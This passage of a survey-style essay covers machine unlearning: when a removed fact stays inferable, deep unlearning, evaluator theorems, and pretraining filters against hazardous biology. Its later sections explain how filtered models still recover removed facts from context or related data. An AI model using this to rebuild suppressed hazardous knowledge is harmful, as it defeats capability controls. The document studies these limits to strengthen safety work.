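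One could instead define the support by the process that produces text, of which the documents are only a sample. But people can write almost anything, including a correct guess at the organism's name, so perhaps every query and answer has some tiny probability and nothing is off the support. The patient who gets penicillin by mistake is a similar case. Such cases show why Zivich and colleagues require a probability of at least $\epsilon$ instead of one just above zero, though someone still has to choose $\epsilon$.

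King and Zeng test whether a question falls inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data points. For a single variable, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest. They applied the test to data on countries, described by characteristics such as trade, infant mortality and type of government. A question about Poland becoming an autocracy in 1990 fell inside the hull, since similar autocracies had existed, but one about Canada becoming an autocracy in 1996 fell outside. The hull can include points outside the support. If the data covered only 0 to 1 and 5 to 6, $x = 3$ would be inside the hull but off the support.

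The test is much less useful for data with many dimensions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. For large $d$, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of the earlier points only if there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ of them, or about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. The paper also reports tests on the 512 features that a trained image network computes from pictures. With 10 of those features, 90–95% of new images from three standard collections fell inside the hull of the training images, but with 30 features, at most 14% did. Image models often handle new pictures well, so being outside the hull is a poor sign that a model will fail. Language models represent text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so Q1 and Q3 would probably fall in the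 same category under this test.

A better approach is to describe queries by the features that matter for the answer. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) separates such features from the full text of hospital notes. A doctor's choice of treatment may depend on a few facts in a long note, and treated and untreated patients can be alike in those facts while their full notes look quite different. Researchers who adjust for the whole text will then see a positivity violation that disappears when they adjust only for those facts. Zhang and Cai show that such a violation makes the effect harder to estimate but leaves it identified. If positivity fails for the facts themselves, the effect is no longer identified.

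An unusually worded Q3 is like the long note, because it resembles many retained documents if we ignore the wording. Q2 also looks familiar if we describe it as a question about the growth limit of a fungus with well-studied relatives. We can describe Q1 as asking which organism causes a leaf disease, and many documents name such organisms, but only for other diseases. Any description that puts Q1 on the support has to leave out which disease it is about, and the answer depends on the disease.

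The choice of features can also introduce an unnoticed assumption. Suppose we describe each $x$ by the smaller of $x$ and 1. Then 3 and 1 have the same description, so the query at $x = 3$ is on the support and the data give its answer as 1. Nearest neighbour gives the same answer, but here it is built into the description. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) has a computer learn a description that keeps what is needed to compare texts fairly and discards enough to restore overlap. This only works if the discarded information doesn't matter for the comparison.

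A filter that removes data also relies on a description of that data. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) examined which sentences still help models learn grammar after a filter has marked the direct examples of a rule. Some were direct examples that the filter had missed. For instance, "those products" shows that "those" goes with a plural noun, but the filter missed it because "products" was not on its list of nouns. Others were related constructions. A test of the rule could therefore be outside the support under the filter's description of sentences but inside it under a linguist's.

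A retrained model's answer depends on the features it learns, and nobody knows exactly what those are before training it. A developer who calls a query off-support should therefore state the description under which it is off-support. For Q1, others can check the claim that "no retained document gives a name for the cause of tarn blight", but not the claim that "the query is unlike the training data".

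### What to do when support is missing

Epidemiologists have several standard responses to missing support. In *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (2010), Petersen, Porter and colleagues regard the responses they review as trade-offs, in which researchers move away from their original question to one the data can answer.

One response is to give a range instead of a single answer. In the invented medical sample, the outcome rate among untreated people in the last group is unknown, but it must be between 0 and 100%. If we take the sample as the whole population, the outcome would affect between 38.7% and 44.8% of people if nobody received treatment, compared with 28.4% if everybody did. Treatment therefore reduces the rate by between 10.3 and 16.4 percentage points, whatever the unknown rate is. The range is fairly narrow because only 15 of the 246 people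 are in the last group.

A useful range for a single query with no support requires an assumption. If $y$ can change by at most 1 for each unit of $x$, its value at $x = 3$ is between −1 and 3, which includes the answers of both learners. For Q2, if tarn blight resembles its relatives, the range is 28 to 32 °C. Q1 has no comparable assumption, so its range contains every possible name.

A range can also account for missing runs. Suppose a developer plans 100 retraining runs but can afford only 80, and 32 of the 80 resulting models reply "I don't know" to Q1. The share for all 100 would be between 32%, if none of the missing 20 models gave that reply, and 52%, if all of them did.

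Another response is to restrict the question to cases with support. Leaving out the 15 people in the last group gives a single figure, a reduction of 14.0 percentage points, but it applies only to the other 231. For unlearning, this means evaluating the model only on queries that the retain set covers, such as Q3 and perhaps Q2. That may be enough to check that the model has kept its useful knowledge, but it doesn't help a developer whose main concern is a dangerous topic, because it excludes the queries that prompted the unlearning.

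A third option is to extrapolate openly. Arbour, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference*, treat many predictions as weighted averages of the outcomes in the data and measure extrapolation by the negative weights. The straight line through the points at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ gives them weights of −2 and 3 when predicting the value at $x = 3$, so the prediction is $-2 \times 0 + 3 \times 1 = 3$. Nearest neighbour gives the point at $x = 1$ a weight of 1 and so has no negative weights. Arbour and colleagues penalize negative weights rather than forbidding them or allowing them freely, and the researcher sets the strength of the penalty. A moderate penalty might lead to weights of −1 and 2 and a prediction of 2. Varying the penalty shows how much the answer depends on assuming a straight line.

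A language model has no single setting like this penalty, but its developers can still declare the extrapolation by publishing the training procedure with the retrained model's answer, and by repeating the test with other architectures or training settings. If several quite different learners all put the growth limit in Q2 near 30 °C, the answer depends little on the choice of learner, though a shared bias could make them all wrong. If they give different names for Q1, the developers can report how often each procedure produces each name, but should not present any name as implied by the remaining documents.

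## Facts that the remaining data still imply

After topic-level removal, no document in the retain set names the fungus that causes tarn blight or gives the temperature at which it stops growing. A model trained on the retain set could still do much better on the temperature than on the name. The temperature is an inferable fact, meaning a removed fact that a model can still work out from the retain set, in this case from information about related fungi. The name is an arbitrary fact, because nothing in the retain set implies it.

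We can measure the difference with the model's loss on a fact, which is $-\ln p$ when the model gives the correct answer probability $p$. Suppose the original model gives each correct answer a probability of 0.8, which is a loss of 0.2 nats. A retrained model that spreads its guesses evenly over the five whole degrees from 28 to 32 gives 31 °C a probability of 0.2, which is a loss of 1.6 nats. Removing the documents adds 1.4 nats to the loss on Q2, compared with 11.3 nats for the organism's name in the earlier example.

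### Piecing together scattered clues

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could work out a censored fact from hints spread across its training data. They gave five well-known cities code names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 further on 25,225 statements about the distance or direction between these cities and others. The other cities were all at least 2,000 km away, and the distances contained random errors. No statement revealed which city a code name stood for, and the test questions contained no clues. The models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They also gave the right local food a probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

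Another task used coin flips. A person would need at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models were not very accurate when asked for a coin's bias, but those trained on the 80% coin gave the answer "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. This difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly.

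Treutlein and colleagues found this ability unreliable, especially for complicated patterns, and doubted that models of the time would show it where safety was at stake. Later models may be more reliable, since GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. The study's training sets also consisted almost entirely of clues, whereas in a real retain set the clues are scattered among many unrelated documents.

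Later studies found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to choose risky options could report that they tended to take risks, although their training examples only implied this. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from training to draw conclusions about examples they see later.

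Whether a fact can be inferred therefore depends on the model as well as the documents. Suppose one retained document lists every species of *Morvella*, and others give the disease that each species except *Morvella pallida* causes. A model that combined them could make a good guess at Q1, but a weaker model trained on the same documents could not.

### Facts that follow from other facts

The relatives' temperatures only make an answer to Q2 probable, but sometimes the remaining facts fully determine the answer. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model has to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. Under the paper's simple rules about families, these two facts imply the forgotten one.

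Wu and colleagues say that a method has deeply unlearned a fact $k$ if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R).$$

$K$ is the set of facts the model knew, $U$ is the set that unlearning removed, and $R$ is a list of rules. The deductive closure, $\Omega$, contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them by the rules. To deeply unlearn the fact about Wyatt, a method must also remove either the fact about Camila's husband or the one about Wyatt's father. There is no reason to prefer one over the other, as with Bizet and Verdi.

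Researchers tested four unlearning methods on four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, using facts about invented families and 48 rules for deducing some facts from others. To fully unlearn a fact, a method had to remove a set of facts so that the rest no longer implied it, which for some facts meant removing more than ten others. The researchers measured how much of a smallest such set each method removed and how many other facts the model kept. No method averaged at least 80% on both measures, even though each test asked it to unlearn only one fact.

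Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, studied real-world facts and found that unlearning often seems much more effective than it is, because evaluations ignore related knowledge. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to remove that knowledge as well. They chose 100 facts about Harry Potter characters that each model knew, such as family relationships, and searched for chains of other known facts that would support them. They then compared three forget sets: the target facts alone, the target facts plus every supporting fact found, and the target facts plus a minimum cut. A minimum cut is the set of supporting facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain found, where facts the model is more confident about weigh more.

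The table gives results for a method that lowers the probability the model assigns to the forget set while continuing to train it on a retain set. The first score ranges from 0 (the supporting chains are as strong as before) to 1 (every chain is broken). The second is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

| Forget set | Qwen3.5-27B: chains broken | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers kept | Gemma4-31B: chains broken | Gemma4-31B: nearby answers kept |
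|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

Unlearning all the supporting facts from Gemma with plain gradient ascent reduced the second score and accuracy on a reasoning test to zero. Unlearning only the minimum cut did much less damage but left many of Gemma's chains usable.

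Deep unlearning and matching the retrained model are different aims. If a developer removes only the sentences that name Camila's child, the retrained model still learns who her husband is and who Wyatt's father is, so it may well name Wyatt as her child. An unlearned model that does the same matches the retrained model but fails at deep unlearning.

The minimum cut would also do little to prevent a good guess on Q2. Removing a few of the 5,000 documents about related fungi would hardly change an estimate based on them, whereas a deduction fails if one link is missing. To make the temperature hard to guess, the developer would have to remove most of the training data about those fungi.

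### How bad should the answer be?

Someone checking an unlearned model needs to know how high its loss on the removed facts should be. With the retrained model available, they could simply measure it. Yang and Yeung ask when an evaluator can do without it. The evaluator in their theorem has several unlearned models to choose from and can observe:

- the loss $q_a$ of each candidate $a$ on the removed facts
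- the losses of the original model on never-learned probes, which are similar facts that no model trained on
- a round-trip residual $r_a$ for each candidate, found by training it on the forget set again and measuring how far it then is from the original model on other text.

The residual is meant to show collateral damage. If unlearning removed only the forget set's influence, relearning the set should return the model to roughly its original state.

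$X$ denotes all these observations. The evaluator also needs the threshold $\tau^*$, the retrained model's loss on the removed facts. A candidate is adequate if its loss on them is at least $\tau^*$ and its distance from the retrained model, on some chosen measure, is at most $\varepsilon$. The threshold is identifiable if a single function $g$ gives $\tau^* = g(X)$ in every situation under consideration.

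The theorem has two assumptions. The first, threshold separation, is that if two situations produce the same $X$ but have different thresholds, no candidate is adequate in both. The second, residual soundness, is that at least one candidate reaches the threshold, and the one with the smallest residual among those that do is close to the retrained model. Under these assumptions, a rule that uses only $X$ and always picks an adequate candidate exists if and only if $\tau^*$ is identifiable from $X$.

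The "if" part follows directly. The evaluator calculates $\tau^*$ from $X$, discards every candidate with a lower loss and picks the remaining one with the smallest residual. By the second assumption, that candidate is adequate.

The proof of the "only if" part compares two worlds that look the same to the evaluator. Suppose the removed fact is tarn blight's growth limit. In one world, its relatives' limits are spread evenly over 40 whole degrees, so the retrained model gives the right answer a probability of 1/40. In the other, they are spread over only five, so the probability is 1/5. The numbers below are invented:

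| | Relatives spread over 40 degrees | Relatives spread over 5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of candidate A | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Loss of candidate B | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Average loss on never-learned probes | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Residuals | A's is smaller | A's is smaller |
| Retrained model's loss (hidden from the evaluator) | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Adequate candidate | B | A |

If all the observations are identical in the two worlds, any fixed rule picks the same candidate in both. Picking A is wrong in the first world, where A retains more information about the topic than a model trained without it would have, and picking B is wrong in the second, where B retains less than such a model would have. No rule based on $X$ can therefore be right in both worlds, even with more probes or a better calculation.

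This is Manski's identification problem again, this time concerning the evaluator's information. An evaluator who could retrain the model or read the documents about the relatives could tell the two worlds apart, so Yang and Yeung limit their result to evaluators who can do neither.

### How strong the assumptions are

For arbitrary facts, the never-learned probes can supply the threshold. This requires a third assumption, counterfactual exchangeability, under which a known function of the probe losses, such as their average, equals the retrained model's loss on the removed facts. It is plausible for Q1 if the probes are names of other organisms that no model has seen. For Q2 it fails, because the retain set contains useful evidence about tarn blight's temperature but not about the probes. (As printed, the assumption also requires the same function to give the same value for the original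 model's losses on the removed facts. That would be odd, since the original model has learned them, but the proof does not need it.)

Yang and Yeung call all three assumptions strong. The "only if" part depends mostly on the first. If the two thresholds were 3.6 and 3.7, one candidate might be close enough to both retrained models, and the evaluator would not need to know which world they were in. The second is also doubtful in practice. In their tests, even the original model usually drifted noticeably from its earlier behaviour when they trained it on the forget set again, so a large residual does not necessarily mean that unlearning did damage.

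The theorem also applies only to rules that never fail. A rule that is usually right could still exist, particularly if the evaluator knows that inferable facts are rare. But the theorem does show that the evaluator must know or assume something about the retain set before treating a high loss as the correct result.

### Measuring how much there was to forget

Yang and Yeung define the headroom as the retrained model's average loss on the removed facts minus the original model's:

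$$G = \overline{\text{loss}}_{\text{retrained}}(F) - \overline{\text{loss}}_{\text{original}}(F).$$

In the example at the start of this section, the headroom is 11.3 nats for Q1 and 1.4 nats for Q2. A large headroom means the original model learned something from the forget set that it would not learn if retrained on the retain set alone, while a headroom near zero means the retrained model would give nearly the same answer.

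They estimate $G$ without the retrained model. They put the evidence for each removed fact in the prompt of the base model, which has not yet learned any of the experiment's invented facts, and measure its loss on that fact. This loss replaces the retrained model's loss in the formula.

A test of the estimate used invented facts. The retain set contained chains of aliases from which a model could work out a removed fact, and the test varied how much of this supporting text was present. It covered five levels of support with five random seeds each, and a matching model was trained without the forget set for each of the 25 cases. The rank correlation between estimated and true headroom was 0.97, so the estimate put the cases in almost exactly the right order. It was off by 1.7 nats on average.

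An error of 1.7 nats is small compared with Q1's headroom of 11.3 nats, but larger than Q2's headroom. The estimate is therefore accurate enough to tell arbitrary facts from inferable ones, but not to set an exact threshold. It also did not predict how much worse the evaluator's choice of candidate would be among facts of the same kind.

The method would be harder to use on a real language model. The experimenters wrote the alias chains themselves, so they knew which evidence to put in the prompt. With 999,000 documents, somebody would have to find that evidence first. A model may also infer less from evidence in a prompt than from the same evidence in training. In the tests by Treutlein and colleagues, GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 clues in the prompt than after training on thousands of them. If that happened here, the estimated headroom would be too high and an inferable fact would look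 arbitrary.

The threshold from never-learned probes fails on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors. A model retrained without the facts to be forgotten had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 on them, compared with around 8 on never-learned probes. For a single token, a loss of 0.5 to 2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 to 0.14, and a loss of 8 to about 0.0003. Yang and Yeung tested 16 unlearned candidates with each of three random seeds, and a statistical comparison with the probes rejected every one for retaining too much. Requiring a loss as high as the probes' would also rule out the retrained model, which is the correct result.

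They attribute the low losses to style, since a model can predict much of an answer from how the other answers are written. This makes TOFU a weaker example than Q2, because a model may predict the words of an answer fairly well without having learned the particular fact in it. The probes may also have differed from TOFU's questions in other ways.

### When the model and the forget set are not enough

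An unlearning method can face the same problem as the evaluator. Gradient ascent, for example, needs only the trained model and the forget set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that, for several standard learning algorithms, no method with only these inputs can match retraining in every case.

Suppose a learner records only the lowest temperature at which any sample stopped growing. One laboratory has measurements of 31, 33 and 40 °C, and another has 31, 38 and 40 °C, so both models store 31. If each laboratory asks to remove the 31 °C measurement, retraining would give 33 for the first and 38 for the second. But the unlearning method receives the same model and the same forget set in both cases, so it cannot determine which answer is right.

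Their theorem covers randomized methods too. Suppose that $N$ training sets contain the same forget set and lead to the same model, but that the models retrained without it are all far apart. The unlearning method must come close to retraining for every training set, and must leave a model almost unchanged when there is nothing to delete. The second condition excludes methods that give the same output whatever the request. Then

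$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{\ln N + \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln(1-u),\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{N-1}{N} - \ln u\right\}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted Rényi divergence, another measure of how different two distributions are, between the method's output and its target. The number $u$, between 0 and 1, bounds the chance of ending up too far from the right model because of randomness in training or in the method. The term $\gamma$ is $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$, where $\alpha > 1$ selects the version of the divergence. For two training sets with $\alpha = 2$, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 3.2 when $u = 0.01$ and at least 7.8 when $u = 0.0001$, so lowering this chance for untouched models weakens the guarantee the method can give.

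The proof of the first bound relies on the method's output having the same distribution in all $N$ cases. To be close to every retrained model, that distribution must give each of $N$ separate regions a reasonable share of its probability. The shares cannot add up to more than 1, so with enough regions some must be too small.

For one common classifier, the hard-margin support vector machine, the retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart after a single deletion, and no finite $\varepsilon$ works for every training set. The result does not apply to learners that store enough about their data. A removal method could always find the right update if the model contained a copy of its whole training set, or if the method had access to the retain set or a good substitute. But storing enough can take much more information than the learner's usual output carries. If the lowest-temperature learner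 has 1,000 measurements from a scale of a million possible values, its usual output carries about 10 bits of information about the data. In the paper's construction, supporting exact removal of up to 100 measurements would take at least about 1,000 bits.

Radić and colleagues have not applied their bounds to modern neural networks, which memorize a lot of their training data. Still, something similar could easily happen with tarn blight. A model trained on the 1,000 documents learns the organism's name so thoroughly that it might be almost the same whether or not three seed catalogues also print the name. When the model is retrained without the documents, whether it can answer Q1 depends on the catalogues. A method that uses only the original model and the 1,000 documents may be unable to detect whether the catalogues were in the training data.

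### A flaw in the standard or a limit of deletion

If tarn blight were dangerous, a model whose unlearning perfectly matched retraining would still give a temperature near 30 °C for Q2. One reading is that the retrained model is the wrong standard for hazardous topics. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a model that must not reason about tigers. Even if its training data never mentions tigers, the model learns about cats, size and stripes, and it needs some of these ideas to understand zebras. A user can then describe a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about it. They conclude that even exact unlearning cannot control what a model does, and that developers also need to filter its inputs and outputs.

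This argument works better for inferable facts than for arbitrary ones. A user could restore the answer to Q1 only by putting the organism's name in the prompt, so they would already know it. For Q2, they would only need to say which fungi are related to the one that causes tarn blight.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that retraining removes the listed examples but not what a model can work out from the rest. A model trained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman might still produce a picture that resembles him. They therefore treat removing data and suppressing outputs as different goals.

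The other reading is that the retrained model accurately shows what deleting data can achieve. Yoon and colleagues allow an unlearned model to keep a capability only if the retrained model also has it. They point out that a retrained model may still give partly correct answers, so a lower score on the removed topic is not always better.

The second reading seems right about unlearning, and the first is right about safety. If the retrained model gets Q2 right, the 1,000 documents were not the only source of the answer. Calling this a failure of unlearning would not help, because no method can remove the influence of documents more completely than never training on them. But a developer who needs the model not to answer has to either remove the documents about the relatives too, which makes the model less useful to farmers and botanists, or stop the model from using what it has learned.

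Experiments on cities, family trees and invented facts cannot show how often this happens with hazardous topics, so that has to be measured separately. A topic may also contain both kinds of fact. Deletion might remove an essential arbitrary detail while leaving everything around it easy to infer, so an average score for the topic could hide the loss of that detail.

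## How models trained without a topic answer questions about it

Tarn blight is invented, but several research groups have removed real topics in the same way. They filter a topic out of the training data, train a model from scratch on the rest, and compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on all the data.

### A model trained without biothreat texts

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about a hazardous area of biology from the training data. They tested the resulting models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless themselves but tend to accompany dangerous knowledge.

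The filter has two stages. The first searches every document for terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the topic, and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. In the second, a small classifier selects which of the other documents to remove. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more of the terms.

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion included more scientific and instructional material. One filtered model used the strict filter throughout, which removed 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. Another used the strict filter in the first phase and both stages in the second, where this removed 4.96%. The scores come from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page on which the research group released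 the models:

| Test | Unfiltered | Strict filter, then two-stage filter | Strict filter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all four options shown | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, each option rated separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
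| HellaSwag (plausible next events) | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

Guessing scores 25% on WMDP-Bio. When the filtered models rated each option separately, they did about as well as guessing, as expected for facts as arbitrary as the organism's name in Q1. When they saw all four options, their lead over guessing was at least half the unfiltered model's. With 868 questions, luck would rarely move a score by more than three points, so their lead needs another explanation.

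The models may be guessing from clues in the answer options. On the original benchmark, always picking the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, but weaker clues may remain. Ordinary biology, which stayed in the training data, may also help a model rule out some wrong options, as knowledge of the related fungi does for Q2. The scores are not enough to distinguish these two explanations.

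An experiment in the same paper suggests that test-taking skill affects scores. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with false information about the topic, expecting this to make the filtered models even more ignorant, but it often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

The filtered models did much better when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of papers on the topic. The filtered models were close to guessing without the abstract but came close to the unfiltered model when the prompt included it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the project, suggests that the small remaining gap may exist because the best answers combine the prompt with stored knowledge.

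This supports the argument Shumailov and colleagues made with their example of tigers. Filtering removed the facts but not the ability to read about them. What a model "would have answered" to Q1 therefore depends on whether it can search the web. A model trained without the 1,000 documents could find one of them online and give the right name.

### How closely the pairs match the counterfactual

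Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). When they filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, so the model kept two-thirds of its lead over guessing. Scores on tests of general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

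A filter that scored better on its own test did not necessarily produce a more ignorant model. One of Chen and colleagues' classifiers was the best at separating harmful from harmless test documents written by a language model. When they added it to their usual filter as a second step, the trained model scored slightly higher on WMDP than the unfiltered model. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.

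Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, point out that to remove an ability, filtering has to find almost every document that teaches it, and that a model may still work out the harmful information from harmless text. A filtered model that answers correctly may therefore have inferred the answer even though the topic was removed, or it may have learned the answer from a document the filter missed, like the seed catalogues that print the organism's name.

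Filters also remove too much. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded nearly a tenth of all documents, and many of them must have been harmless biology that shared some vocabulary with the topic. The resulting model's scores therefore reflect the loss of documents containing certain words, not just documents about the topic.

The twins differ in other ways too. O'Brien and colleagues wanted all their models to train on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones saw some of the remaining documents twice. Chen and colleagues kept the number of documents equal by starting from a larger pool. Both teams chose a version of history (b), in which other text replaces what was removed, rather than history (a), in which training is shorter. This choice probably has little effect on answers about the topic, but nobody tested it.

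Chance is harder to rule out. One filtered model beat the unfiltered model by seven points on LAMBADA, a benchmark unrelated to biothreats, while the other gained only 0.2. The larger gain could come from the documents that replaced filtered ones in the last phase of training, or from luck. EleutherAI lists only one model for each combination of filters, so there are no repeated runs to compare. WMDP-Bio scores, however, fell with every filter that has published results, by about 6 to 10 points when averaged across the two formats. This consistent drop is much more convincing than a difference of one or two points between filters.

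### What filtered models write

None of these scores show what a filtered model would say if someone asked it a question. A multiple-choice test records which option the model rates highest, so it records an answer even when the model has no relevant knowledge. The *Deep Ignorance* models provide little evidence on this because they had no post-training. According to EleutherAI, they often repeat themselves and do not follow instructions.

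In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, including training them to chat. They removed medicine from the training data, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to keep neighbouring subjects such as biology.

The study compared three kinds of filtering. The first removed whole documents. The second, called loss masking, left medical tokens in place but did not train the model to predict them. The third also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never saw them. Filtering individual tokens made a large difference because medical tokens appeared in most documents. Only about 23% of the documents contained none, and half of the tokens in the documents that the document filter removed were not medical.

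With the placeholder, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, it did about as well as one trained with 1/30. This suggests that the 200 passing mentions of tarn blight could matter far more than their number implies.

On two medical exams, the filtered models scored near chance. Rathi and Radford then asked them common health questions and published the replies to five questions chosen at random. The unfiltered model usually answered sensibly. The filtered models went wrong in several ways:

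- Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three took "cold" to mean low temperature. One described Covid as a temperature below 0 °C.
- Asked whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be corrected, the model trained without medical documents described a rare genetic disorder of the pancreas and made up a figure for how common it is.
- Asked whether lung cancer can be cured, the model trained with placeholders said yes and recommended regular lung cleaning and keeping the lungs out of sunlight.
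- Asked about a blood clot in an artery, the model trained with loss masking called it an infection.

Other replies repeated the same phrase until they reached the length limit. None of the 15 sample replies from filtered models included "I don't know" or an equivalent statement.

The errors in the replies reflect the remaining data. "Cold" still has its everyday meaning in text about weather, and diabetes is close to diabetic retinopathy, as a relative is to *Morvella pallida*. Some replies also seem to reflect the chat training. The model trained with placeholders contradicted itself about retinopathy and then offered a revised version of the user's text, which the user had not asked for. It presumably learned to do this from examples of editing.

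These models are tiny by current standards. A larger one would probably write more fluently about a subject it hadn't been trained on, and might also answer more accurately. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that this could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

### Training a filtered model to refuse

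Rathi and Radford then trained the chat models a little further on health questions paired with one-sentence refusals and ordinary requests paired with ordinary replies. On new questions, the model trained with placeholders refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

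Rathi and Radford think a model can recognize a subject it has never learned because it only has to tell words it has trained on from words it has not. This fits their measurements, in which the filtered models' internal activity separated medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model's did, but was worse at separating neurology from infectious disease.

Studies of toxic language have found the opposite, that models which saw less of it in pretraining are harder to train to refuse it. Rathi and Radford explain the difference by noting that toxic text consists largely of words that also appear in harmless text, so a filtered model cannot recognize it by unfamiliar words.

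On Q1, a model trained on the same retain set could therefore either invent a Latin name or politely refuse to answer, and the difference might depend on a few thousand post-training examples.

### Image classifiers that never saw a class

Image classifiers are a simpler case because they can give only a fixed set of answers. A classifier retrained without some of its dog pictures can usually still recognize the missing ones as dogs, because it has learned from the rest.

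An image classifier trained without any pictures of dogs has no label for them, so it must assign each dog to another class. *Toward Efficient Data-Free Unlearning* (2024) tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as dogs, cats and trucks. A model retrained without the dog pictures labelled many dogs as cats, horses or deer.

A toy example in *Deep Unlearning* (2023) shows why, using four classes of points clustered around the corners of a square. When the model is retrained without one class, the boundaries between the other three extend into the empty corner and split it among the nearest classes. The model has learned nothing about that corner but must still assign every point in it to a class, so it does so by extending the boundaries it learned from the remaining data.

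*On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) says that earlier work largely overlooked how retrained models behave on the removed class. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) shows that many unlearning methods only reduce the probability of the removed label, so an attacker can expose them by looking at the probabilities of similar labels, which do not match those of a model that never saw the class.

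Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's method estimates the retrained model's output. Suppose the original classifier gives a photograph a 90% chance of being a dog, 6% a cat, 3% a horse and 1% a truck. The method removes "dog" and scales up the rest in proportion, to 60%, 30% and 10%. It then shifts more of the probability to the classes most similar to dogs and trains the original model to output the resulting probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the gap between its models and retrained models under the new attack was 46% smaller than with the best earlier method.

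In this setting, people can partly predict, without retraining the model, how it will answer a query outside its training data. They can do this because the model has only nine labels left, and some of those classes clearly resemble dogs. Q1 is harder to predict because a language model can write any name or none, and similarities between diseases are little help in predicting the names of the organisms that cause them.

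### Falling back on a default

A retrained classifier's answer for a dog still depends on the picture. Inputs further from the training data can bring out the drift that *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* reported, towards the best single prediction a model could make without the input:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i).$$

Here $y_1, \ldots, y_N$ are the correct outputs in the training data and $L$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. For a classifier, $f^*$ is the share of each label in the training data. Most of the eight datasets in the experiments contained images, and one contained product reviews.

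This happens because unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker signals in the later layers of a network. The output then comes mainly from the biases, which are fixed numbers that the network adds regardless of the input, and training tends to set these so that they give roughly $f^*$ on their own. The pattern did not hold for some inputs, such as adversarial ones, which someone has altered to mislead a model.

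When shown a dog, a classifier trained on equal numbers of images from the other nine classes favours cats, horses and deer. Dogs must therefore be close enough to the remaining animals for the picture to affect the answer. If they were unfamiliar enough, the classifier would give each label a probability of about 11%. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) describes a result between these two. Its classifier gave images of a forgotten class other labels, but with much lower confidence than for images that belonged to those classes. This is only indirect evidence, because that classifier had gone through unlearning rather than retraining.

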